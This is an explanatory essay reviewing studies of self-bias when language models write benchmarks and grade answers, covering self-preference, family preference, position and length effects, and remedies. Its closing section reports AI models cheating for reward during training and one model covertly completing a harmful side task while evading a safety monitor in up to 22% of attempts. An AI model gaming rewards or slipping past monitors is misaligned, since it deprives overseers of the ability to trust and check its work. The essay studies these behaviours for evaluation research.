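A text has no single correct translation, so the model that wrote it influences the scores through its grading instead. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three translated every text, and the model that wrote the text graded each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks and averaged the ranks, so 1 is the best possible result.

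| Author and grader of the test | Gemini's average rank | GPT's average rank | Claude's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others.

Xu and colleagues define a model's bias as its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests. Claude's rank was 1.123 on its own test and averaged (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = 1.673 on the other two, so its bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. A lower rank is better, so Claude ranked about half a place higher on its own test than on the others. The bias is −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT. Half a place is a lot here because many translations must have tied for the better place. Three ranks without ties would average 2, and these average about 1.4.

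The peer rankings used as the reference are themselves biased, which exaggerates the result. Suppose three models are equally good and each always ranks itself first, with no ties. A fair rank for each would be 2. Each gets 1 from itself and an average of 2.5 from the others, so the formula gives −1.5, although each model has moved itself up by only one place. Xu and colleagues accept that their figure measures preference relative to peers, not distance from the truth. The bias is still hard to dispute, since three models can't all be the best.

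To find out how much of a model's advantage comes from writing the texts, the researchers replaced the model's grades with those of MetricX, a separate program that scores translations. They also had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
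| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone for all three models, and the differences are statistically significant. It is larger than the bias from grading alone only for Claude. The grading-only figures come from different texts, so this second comparison is rough, but they suggest that grading contributes at least as much as writing. An evaluator who can take only one of the two jobs away from the model should probably take away the grading.

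The experiment also suggests that writing a text helps its author partly by letting it avoid difficulty. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation along with each Bemba text, it wrote texts that were much easier to translate, with a MetricX error score of 2.7 instead of 8.5. But leaving out the reference translation did not remove the bias. Claude's bias on Bemba was −0.62 with reference translations and −0.76 without.

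Style seems to matter too. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara the writing sometimes broke down, and 22% of Gemini's texts repeated a phrase over and over. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini translated all the repetitions as "various other activities", which reads well but hides the fault in the question, so a more literal translator would have looked worse.

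The evidence behind that example is thin. The published percentages imply that Gemini carried the repetition over into English in 47 of its 52 broken Aymara texts, while its rivals each did so in 49. In Bemba, it was 30 of 37 for Gemini against 32 and 35 for its rivals. A comparison of more and less varied texts gives better evidence that variety matters. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers compared the 50 most like the model's other texts with the 50 least like them, still using MetricX. Bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to slightly above zero for Claude.

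All of this happened in languages the models write badly. When they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Translating into those languages is still hard, so the drop can't be explained by every model getting full marks. That might explain the drop for Chinese into English, where Gemini and GPT gave nearly every translation a 6. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade ordinary chat questions. In English and Korean, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and about −0.2 for GPT. In Bemba it was −0.385 for Gemini, −0.180 for Claude and still about −0.2 for GPT. The large biases in the translation tests are therefore a poor guide to the bias in a test written in English, though GPT's results show that an English test can still be biased.

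### Stronger models and mixed results

The clearest recent experiment, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), changes only which model writes the test. The test measures how well models judge conversations. An author model writes two conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one of them, such as a contradiction or an evasive answer. The candidate has to say which conversation is better, which turn contains the flaw and what kind of flaw it is. Twenty-one models took one version written by GPT-5.5 and another by Claude Opus 4.7.

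| Candidate | Rank on GPT-5.5's test | Rank on Claude Opus 4.7's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |

The other 19 models kept almost the same order (rho = 0.979). So self-bias persisted as models improved, and these tests were in English. The Claude version had only 107 usable pairs of conversations, compared with 652 in the other version, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Still, one author model moved eight places and the other five, both in the expected direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

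The answer key still depends on the author model's judgement, even when that model plants the flaws itself to keep mistakes out of the key. For example, one type of flaw is a "disorganised" answer, which gives correct facts in a muddled order. Whether an answer is muddled is partly a matter of taste, and the key follows the author model's judgement. An automated check rejected 130 of 174 attempts at this flaw, often because the supposedly muddled answer was clear.

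Other studies from 2026 found a smaller advantage. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write nearly 17,000 questions in nine sets and removed those a checking process flagged as unclear or wrongly answered. They compared each model family's accuracy on its own members' tests with its accuracy on other families' tests and found mostly modest differences. In computer science, the GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on their own family's questions and the Gemini models 1.8 points higher, while the Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower and Claude 9.1 points lower.

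Those gaps aren't adjusted for difficulty, and *BenchBench* warns that a family may write harder questions. The published averages allow a rough correction. On the questions a program could mark, the panel scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's test than on the others, and about 3 points lower on Claude's. After that correction, Qwen has an advantage of about 1 point on its own questions, while Claude still has a disadvantage of about 6. Writing a test evidently doesn't always help the model that wrote it, at least once the worst answer keys have been removed.

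*DevBench* (2026) found no clear advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the test. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote code-completion tasks, and nine newer models attempted them. Sharing a developer with the task's writer had a small effect that was not statistically significant, and the rankings on the three writers' tasks agreed closely, with a rho of at least 0.91. People had derived the types of task from records of real programmers at work. Each reference solution had to run and pass its tests, and human reviewers who didn't know which model had written a task rejected 122 tasks. These controls left the writers little room to influence the subject or supply a wrong solution. None of the three writers took the test, so the results can rule out a large advantage for models from the same developer but don't show whether a model does better on tasks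 it wrote itself.

*RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of how models weigh competing social roles, includes a smaller check in which one of the models tested had also written scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 on its own scenarios and 73.5 on those written by Gemini 2.5.

One plausible explanation for these results is that the bias grows with how much control a model has over the test it writes. The bias was large when one model wrote and graded a test in a language it knew poorly, and when the answer key depended on the model's own idea of what counts as a flaw. It was small when people chose the kinds of task and a computer checked the answers. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

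### What the remedies achieved

Yuan and colleagues tried a remedy for each of the three causes. To address subject, the models writing the tests pooled their lists of topics. To address style, they reworded one another's questions. To address the answer key, each model read the other models' answers and reasoning before settling on its own answer. The researchers then mixed questions from several models into one test, first in equal shares and then with more questions from models whose tests gave results that agreed with the group's.

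They judged each version by its remaining self-bias and by its Pearson correlation with a human-made test, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they show no such pattern. These are the results for mathematics:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One author, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Questions reworded by other authors | 0.107 | 0.80 |
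| Key checked against other models' answers | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, authors mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, authors weighted by agreement | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two methods of writing tests, the full package raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and used about 30% more computation. Most of the increase came from mixing authors. Weighting them added 0.02 in mathematics and 0.03 to 0.04 in the other two subjects.

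Mistakes in the answer key looked like the main cause of self-bias, yet the remedy aimed at them cut it by only 8% in mathematics and 27% in language understanding. One likely reason is that the model that wrote the test still decides the key after reading the other answers, and if it is confidently wrong, it may stay wrong. The share of correct answers in the keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and in Gemini's tests it fell slightly. Checking the key by hand or by running code would be a much stronger remedy than leaving the check to the model that made the mistake.

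Choosing varied texts also reduced bias less when the model that wrote the test graded it too. In the full translation set-up, taking the 50 most varied texts instead of the 50 most alike reduced Gemini's bias from −0.400 to −0.250 and Claude's from −0.685 to −0.600, and made no significant difference for GPT. Varying the texts doesn't stop a model from preferring its own translations when it grades. Xu and colleagues also mention having a different model paraphrase the texts, but warn that this could introduce the second model's bias.

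A blunter remedy is to exclude each model from the test it wrote. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and answered all the others' problems. Each model therefore faces a different set of questions, as in League of LLMs. *MathDuels* allows for this by treating each problem as an opponent in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the problem's difficulty as its strength. Failing a harder problem then lowers a model's score less.

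*MathDuels* also lets a verifier model overrule the problem's author. If any contestant disagrees with the author's answer, the verifier reads all the answers and either picks one as the new key or discards the problem. It discarded 11 of 570 problems. A second verifier, run on 414 of the problems, made the same decision to keep or discard 97.5% of the time, and chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. The researchers checked by hand the two problems where the verifiers chose different answers, and found that each verifier had been wrong once.

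Some circularity remains. The main verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant and finished as the best solver. Its close agreement with Gemini makes favouritism unlikely to matter much, but Gemini was a contestant too. The check also misses an error in the answer key if every contestant makes the same error, because no answer then differs from the key. The 19 contestants include some models twice, at high and low reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 at high effort answered problems written by GPT-5.4 at low effort, which is close to sitting its own test. Excluding all models related to the one that wrote the problem would prevent this but leave fewer answers per problem.

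### Whether a group of authors escapes the circle

Mixing authors reduces self-bias mostly by dilution, because each author writes a smaller share of the questions. With the other three remedies in place, a single author's self-bias in mathematics was 0.100. Dilution alone would reduce this to about 0.033 with three equal authors and 0.014 with seven. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 and 0.008.

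Splitting the writing of a test among several models makes comparisons between them fairer, since each has an advantage on the questions it wrote. It does less for a model outside the group. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on its own questions. If it writes the whole test, it gains 10 points overall. If five models each write a fifth, each gains 2 points overall, so none has an edge over the other four, but a sixth model that wrote nothing is at a 2-point disadvantage to all of them.

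Weighting the authors makes the group's opinion count for more. The method starts with equal weights and scores every author on the mixed test. It then compares those scores with the scores on each author's own test, gives more weight to the authors whose tests correlate best with the mixed test, and repeats until the weights settle. Yuan and colleagues prove that the weights always settle on a single answer, but that answer can still be wrong because the method uses the mixed test in place of human judgement. If four of seven authors share a false belief, their tests will tend to agree with the mixed test and gain weight, while an author that doesn't share the belief may lose weight.

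In their experiments with seven models writing questions, the weights closely matched the real differences in self-bias (a correlation of 0.95), and the final test agreed well with MATH. With three models, the correlation was only 0.45, and weighting barely improved the agreement with MATH, from 0.909 to 0.912. Weighting would therefore do little for a peer interview with three models. These checks also relied on MATH, a test that people wrote. Someone who builds a model-written test because no human-written one exists can compute the same weights but can't find out whether they are right.

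Having a test written by a model that isn't being ranked avoids the direct form of self-bias. In *RankJudge*, the 19 models that wrote no tests kept nearly the same order whichever model wrote the test. In Xu and colleagues' Bemba test, Gemini, GPT and Claude also ranked three weaker open models in the same order, although GPT placed Qwen3 32B about a quarter of a place lower than the others did. Using an outside author works for most of a leaderboard but is harder at the top, where the models most capable of writing a demanding test are usually the ones people want to compare.

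## Self-preference when models grade

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers by others. How often a judge picks its own answers is a poor measure of this, because those answers may be better. As an illustration, two hypothetical judges each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, where exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct.

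| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right, rival's wrong | 80 questions, picks own on 76 | 40 questions, picks own on 36 |
| Own answer wrong, rival's right | 20 questions, picks own on 4 | 60 questions, picks own on 24 |
| Picks own overall | 80% | 60% |
| Picks own when it is wrong | 20% | 40% |

A picks its own answers more often overall, but that rate overstates its self-preference because A was right on 80 of the questions, and its answers should win those. On the questions each judge got wrong, B picks its own answer twice as often as A does.

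A common shortcut is to subtract the judge's accuracy from its win rate, which gives 0 for A and 20 points for B. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show why this can mislead. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is the right one, r the rate at which it picks its own right answers, and w the rate at which it picks its own wrong ones. Then

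win rate − a = (1 − a)w − a(1 − r)

The first term is unearned credit the judge gave itself, and the second is earned credit it withheld from itself. For A, both terms are 0.04 and cancel, so the shortcut hides A's four undeserved picks. Using only w avoids this but requires ground truth. For a summary or a chat reply, researchers have to use ratings from humans or other models in its place.

### Recognition and familiarity

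Researchers had already noticed GPT-4 favouring its own answers in chat benchmarks. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it chose the better summary and the one it had written. The preference and recognition scores are the average probabilities it gave to its own summary in each task, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

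GPT-4 scored 0.71 for self-preference on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, with recognition scores of 0.67 and 0.75. Llama 2's scores were all close to 0.5. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so some of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was justified, but probably not all of it. These percentages aren't quite comparable with GPT-4's scores, which also include comparisons with human-written summaries, where its self-preference was strongest.

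To find out whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to pick out their own summaries and checked whether their preferences changed too. They also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. These are GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail:

| Training | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary, on XSUM | 0.74 | 0.75 |
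| Pick its own summary, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Self-preference rose with self-recognition, even when the training articles came from the other collection. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as initial evidence for a causal link, and they cite as further support that models trained on unrelated tasks show the same relationship.

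But the last two rows suggest a simpler explanation. Training GPT-3.5 on length taught it nothing about authorship, yet changed both scores by a similar amount. The model had probably learned to pick the longer summary and kept doing so whatever the prompt asked, since the prompts are nearly identical and the answer is always "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise have kept picking it regardless of the prompt. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about judges that haven't been trained to recognise their own writing.

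The main rival explanation needs no recognition at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, which means text that the judge finds predictable. If a model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each in light of the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A text has a perplexity of 4 if the model assigns each word a probability of 1/4, and 20 if it assigns each word 1/20. A model mostly writes words it assigns a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If this is why a judge favours its own text, it should also favour text by a closely related model, or a person's text that happens to be predictable, and telling the judge who wrote the text shouldn't matter.

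A reader commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the self-recognition paper also suggested that a judge has to answer the question again, at least implicitly, and compare the two answers. In the earlier example about the Earth's crust, a model with the misconception will approve of "silicon" whoever wrote it, but that answer appears most often in the model's own work. This would inflate the model's score, but the cause would be a mistake it makes both when answering and when grading, rather than favouritism.

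### How much survives a fair comparison

Even the rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answers can exaggerate self-preference. The questions a judge got wrong are the ones it finds hard, so it may have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on those questions, whoever wrote them. Suppose Judge B picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers 38% of the time. It is a poor judge but has almost no self-preference. If Judge A's rates are 20% and 5%, it is a better judge than B but more biased toward its own answers.

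Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. For each question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, they found other models that also got it wrong. They then measured how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer over the right one than it chose another model's wrong answer over the right one. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

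That figure makes the bias sound more thoroughly debunked than it is. The starting quantity is how often a judge picks its own wrong answer, and a judge tossing a coin would do so half the time. Most of what the control removes is guesswork of this kind. The size of the remainder matters more, and on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, it was large for the bigger models:

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess over others' wrong answers |
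|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19% | −13 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 23 points |

The big models got few questions wrong, so their figures are based on 50 to 109 questions each. Their wrong answers may also be better argued than the smaller comparison models' wrong answers, which would make some of the excess deserved in a sense. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but noisier results when they used only comparison models of similar ability. The results also held up when they used only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. This is evidence that the forum reader's explanation is incomplete, because a judge that merely repeats its mistake should rate the same mistake just as highly when another model makes it.

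The effect was smaller on other tasks. On competition mathematics, the control removed nearly all of it on average. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the worse summary, they were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick it than a comparably poor summary by another model. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and each result used only 59 to 173 of them, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size. But the news summary data, which launched the idea of self-preference, are no longer good evidence for it.

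For open-ended questions, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. For example, when asked how to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. Three human experts grouped 1,000 deliberately hard cases by quality, and their groups agreed with this rule on 80% of pairs.

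Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, once in each order, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. Yang and colleagues took the rate at which a model consistently chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it consistently chose a designated answer from a pair by two other models. They also checked whether each model could identify the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

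| Judge | Spots the clearly better answer | Picks own | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 40% | 37% | +2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 12% | 27% | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Seven spotted the clearly better answer less than 80% of the time, which makes their bias hard to interpret. Of the other 13, which were competent judges, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8. Competent judges can therefore be biased in either direction. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed by 20 points, so an evaluator can't assume that a new version of a fair judge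 is still fair.

The baseline does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. In a pair written by two other models, either answer may be the designated one, so a preference that helps one answer hurts the other by the same amount. The baseline therefore equals half the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped. This corrects for judges that choose by position, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

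### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier identified the right model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it.

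Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than they gave other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With those two judges included, it was 0.18. Leaving out two of the ten judges makes the lower estimate a little less convincing, but a second analysis, which kept all ten and allowed each its own level of bias, also found no significant average effect.

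Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the perplexity explanation, since each judge should find its own pattern of choices familiar. I think this is a weak test, because perplexity depends mainly on wording and every model was choosing from the same sentences.

Their second experiment is more telling. They took pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally, one by the judge and one by another model. They showed each selection to the judge twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the judge's own, and all ten judges showed this preference. Six of them raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them. Familiarity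 can't explain the difference, because the selection was the same under both labels.

The effect also appeared when the same judges reviewed research proposals. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall score and 0.24 to novelty, but took 0.12 off feasibility. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect with GPT-4. On XSUM, its preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped labels. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, so a label doesn't always outweigh the text.

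These experiments show that a judge treats work differently when told the work is its own. In most peer interviews the judge isn't told who wrote the work, and the experiments don't show that it can recognise its own.

### Relatives of the judge

Family preference is the same tendency applied to models from the judge's own developer or lineage. In League of LLMs, it was hard to tell whether the in-family advantage came from this preference or from OpenAI's models writing better code. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used more judges and far more data. Twelve models that can read images wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores.

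To separate favouritism from quality, Koyama and colleagues put every judge's scores on the same scale, so that harsh and lenient judges were comparable. For each caption writer, they measured how far each judge's score was from the average across all judges. Every judge scored its own captions above that average. The gap was 0.55 standard deviations for GPT-4o, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for the open model InternVL2.5. Gemini once gave its own caption full marks although the caption described a pile of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

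Standard deviations show how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points its favouritism adds. If 11 judges agree almost perfectly about a model's captions and the model itself rates them slightly higher, the model can score very high on this measure. But no judge scored below zero, and about half would have if there were no bias.

Some models also favoured others in their family. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen, and nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were above average. One of the four, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, so models in the same family can have different developers. LLaVA-1.5 scored its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above average, respectively. Both successors reuse parts of the LLaVA line's training material, which could explain the high scores.

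Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found much weaker self-preference when models with different trained characters judged the same stories. A judge's character shifted the scores it gave, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family. A judge's general taste may therefore affect scores more than any bias towards its own character or family, and hiding the author's name wouldn't remove the effect of that taste.

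Shared mistakes could also make a judge appear to prefer its own model family. The Decoder describes experiments in which judges tended to favour models that make errors similar to their own. A judge can do this without knowing that a candidate is related to it, and it could favour a model from a different developer for the same reason.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different baselines to measure how a judge treats its own work, which explains some of the apparent conflict between them.

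| Study | What the judge's treatment of its own work is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Its treatment of other models' wrong or inferior answers | Often near zero, but up to 23 points for large models |
| Yang and colleagues | Half the share of its verdicts on other models' answers that survive a change of order | From −23 to +31 points |
| Chae and colleagues | Its usual strictness and other judges' scores for the same selection | No average effect without labels |
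| Koyama and colleagues | Other judges' scores for the same captions | Positive for all 12 judges |

Yang and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 judges were significantly biased, while Chae and colleagues found an average bias of roughly zero across judges. Both results are consistent with judges that have real biases in opposite directions. The 20 figures Yang and colleagues published average less than 2 points in favour of self, because the positive and negative biases nearly cancel. The judges Chae and colleagues studied varied a lot around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality being scored.

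Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, but disfavoured its own chat answers by 15 points in the study by Yang and colleagues. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. On a multiple-choice question, a judge can repeat the mistake it made when answering. Choosing between two good explanations of how to clean a showerhead depends on style, and a model may well rate another model's style higher than its own.

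Roytburg and colleagues put Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference at +7 points, while Yang and colleagues put it at −6. The task can't explain the difference, because both studies tested the model on questions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The more likely reason is that they measured self-preference differently. Yang and colleagues count only choices that stay the same when the answers are reordered, and this model made such a choice in favour of its own answer 2% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues use the probability the judge gives to each answer, which also captures weaker preferences.

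Only Koyama and colleagues found that every judge favours itself. This may be because their models were mostly small and their task was captioning. But nobody has applied their measure to the chat models that seemed to disfavour themselves, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is real and how much comes from the way it was measured.

### Position, length and style

A judge that always picks the first answer will look completely self-preferring if its own answer always comes first. Panickssery and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. Couch (2025) found substantial position bias in all three judges tested in *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements*. Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring any one model on average, but it leaves a lot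 of noise in individual verdicts.

Length and layout are harder to deal with because they are part of the answer. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases after the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% after they changed the length. If GPT-4o tends both to choose lists and to write them, it will favour its own answers because of their layout rather than their authorship.

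An evaluator also can't correct for length by assuming that judges always prefer longer answers. In Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, a company's analysis of its own benchmark, the winning answers were shorter than the losing ones in 17 of 22 tasks. Winning newsletters averaged 627 tokens (words or pieces of words) and losing ones 1,368, but winning executive summaries were longer than losing ones. Some of this is surely deserved, since rambling makes a newsletter worse. To separate a judge's taste from the quality of the answers, an evaluator can give it versions of the same answer that differ only in length or layout, and repeat this for each kind of task.

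### What an evaluator can do

Hiding authorship is the obvious first step because it is easy and removes the 0.43-point label effect that Chae and colleagues measured. As well as removing model names, the evaluator should check the judge's instructions for phrases such as "your previous answer", which are easy to miss when a model reviews and improves its own drafts. Hiding the label does not remove any clues to authorship in the text itself.

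Zheng and colleagues asked for every verdict in both orders, which doubles the cost of grading but handles position bias well. The evaluator can then average the two verdicts or keep only those that agree. In the summary experiment, the second option would discard about a quarter of GPT-4's verdicts and nearly nine-tenths of Llama 2's. When a judge is as inconsistent as Llama 2, it is better to find another than to trust the few verdicts that remain.

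In League of LLMs, no model grades itself, which removes direct self-preference but gives strict judges a small unfair advantage. Suppose four models write equally good answers, and three of them give every answer 7 points while the fourth gives every answer 4. The strict model's answers average 7, because only the lenient models grade them, while the other models' answers average (7 + 7 + 4)/3 = 6. Putting every judge's scores on the same scale before averaging them, as Koyama and colleagues did, largely prevents this.

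The case for paraphrasing answers is weaker. In principle, it should remove stylistic cues that a judge might recognise or find familiar. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an earlier paraphrasing experiment, using questions about long reading passages. With the control, two of the three judges showed no self-preference for paraphrasing to remove. Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite their research proposals in a uniform style, and the labels still shifted the scores. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors or the paraphraser's own style, so I would paraphrase a sample of answers and check whether the ranking changes, which would show that style was affecting it.

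Changing how the judge reaches its verdict has had mixed results. Asking it to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some of the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, but increased it for the Qwen models and on MMLU. Yang and colleagues had more success by asking judges to pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and taking the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, so the other three improved by only 10% to 19% on average.

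The best evidence is for using a mixed panel of judges. Koyama and colleagues combined five judges, and the panel favoured InternVL2.5's captions by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 3.03 when InternVL2.5 judged alone. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did on one set of captions and slightly less well on another. A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2, an open model from Nvidia, agreed with people better than GPT-4o did on both sets, though with a little more self-preference. Adding judges therefore doesn't always help. The five-judge panel also overcorrected in one case, marking LLaVA-OneVision's captions 0.90 standard deviations below average.

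Koyama and colleagues chose the members of these panels and set their weights using about 30,000 captions that people had rated. An evaluator without human ratings can still average several unrelated judges, but can't tell which of them deserve more weight or whether they all share the same preferences.

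## Using an older model to grade a newer one

One way to stop a judge from grading its own answers is to use a model that isn't being tested. For a developer about to release a new model, the obvious choice is its previous one. Nobody in particular seems to have proposed this design, but there is a good case for it. People have used and tested the older model for months, so they know some of its weaknesses. Its weights don't change, so it can apply the same standard to successive releases.

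Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test in which the previous model, Mythos 5, was both interviewer and judge. Anthropic started from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards acted these out with Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 then scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud.

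When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's. That assessment was also automated, so some of the confidence in Mythos 5 as a judge may depend on grades from an even older model.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. The comparison suggests that Mythos 5 also graded its own transcripts. If so, it rated itself worse than its successor, which is mild evidence against self-preference, though Mythos 5 could still be lenient towards all Claude models.

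The same document describes how Anthropic had Opus 4.8 search the training records of every model since Claude Opus 4.6 for cheating that had earned a reward. In a large group of coding tasks, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Because Opus 4.8 judged every model, a change of judge can't explain the drop.

The judge may still be worse at spotting a newer model's cheating. Suppose two models each cheat in 0.20% of episodes, and the judge catches 80% of the older model's cheating but only 40% of the newer one's. The recorded rates are 0.16% and 0.08%, so cheating appears to have halved. Such a gap is plausible. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task in secret, it succeeded without triggering an alert from an Opus 4.8 monitor in up to 22% of attempts, the highest rate of any model the company had released.

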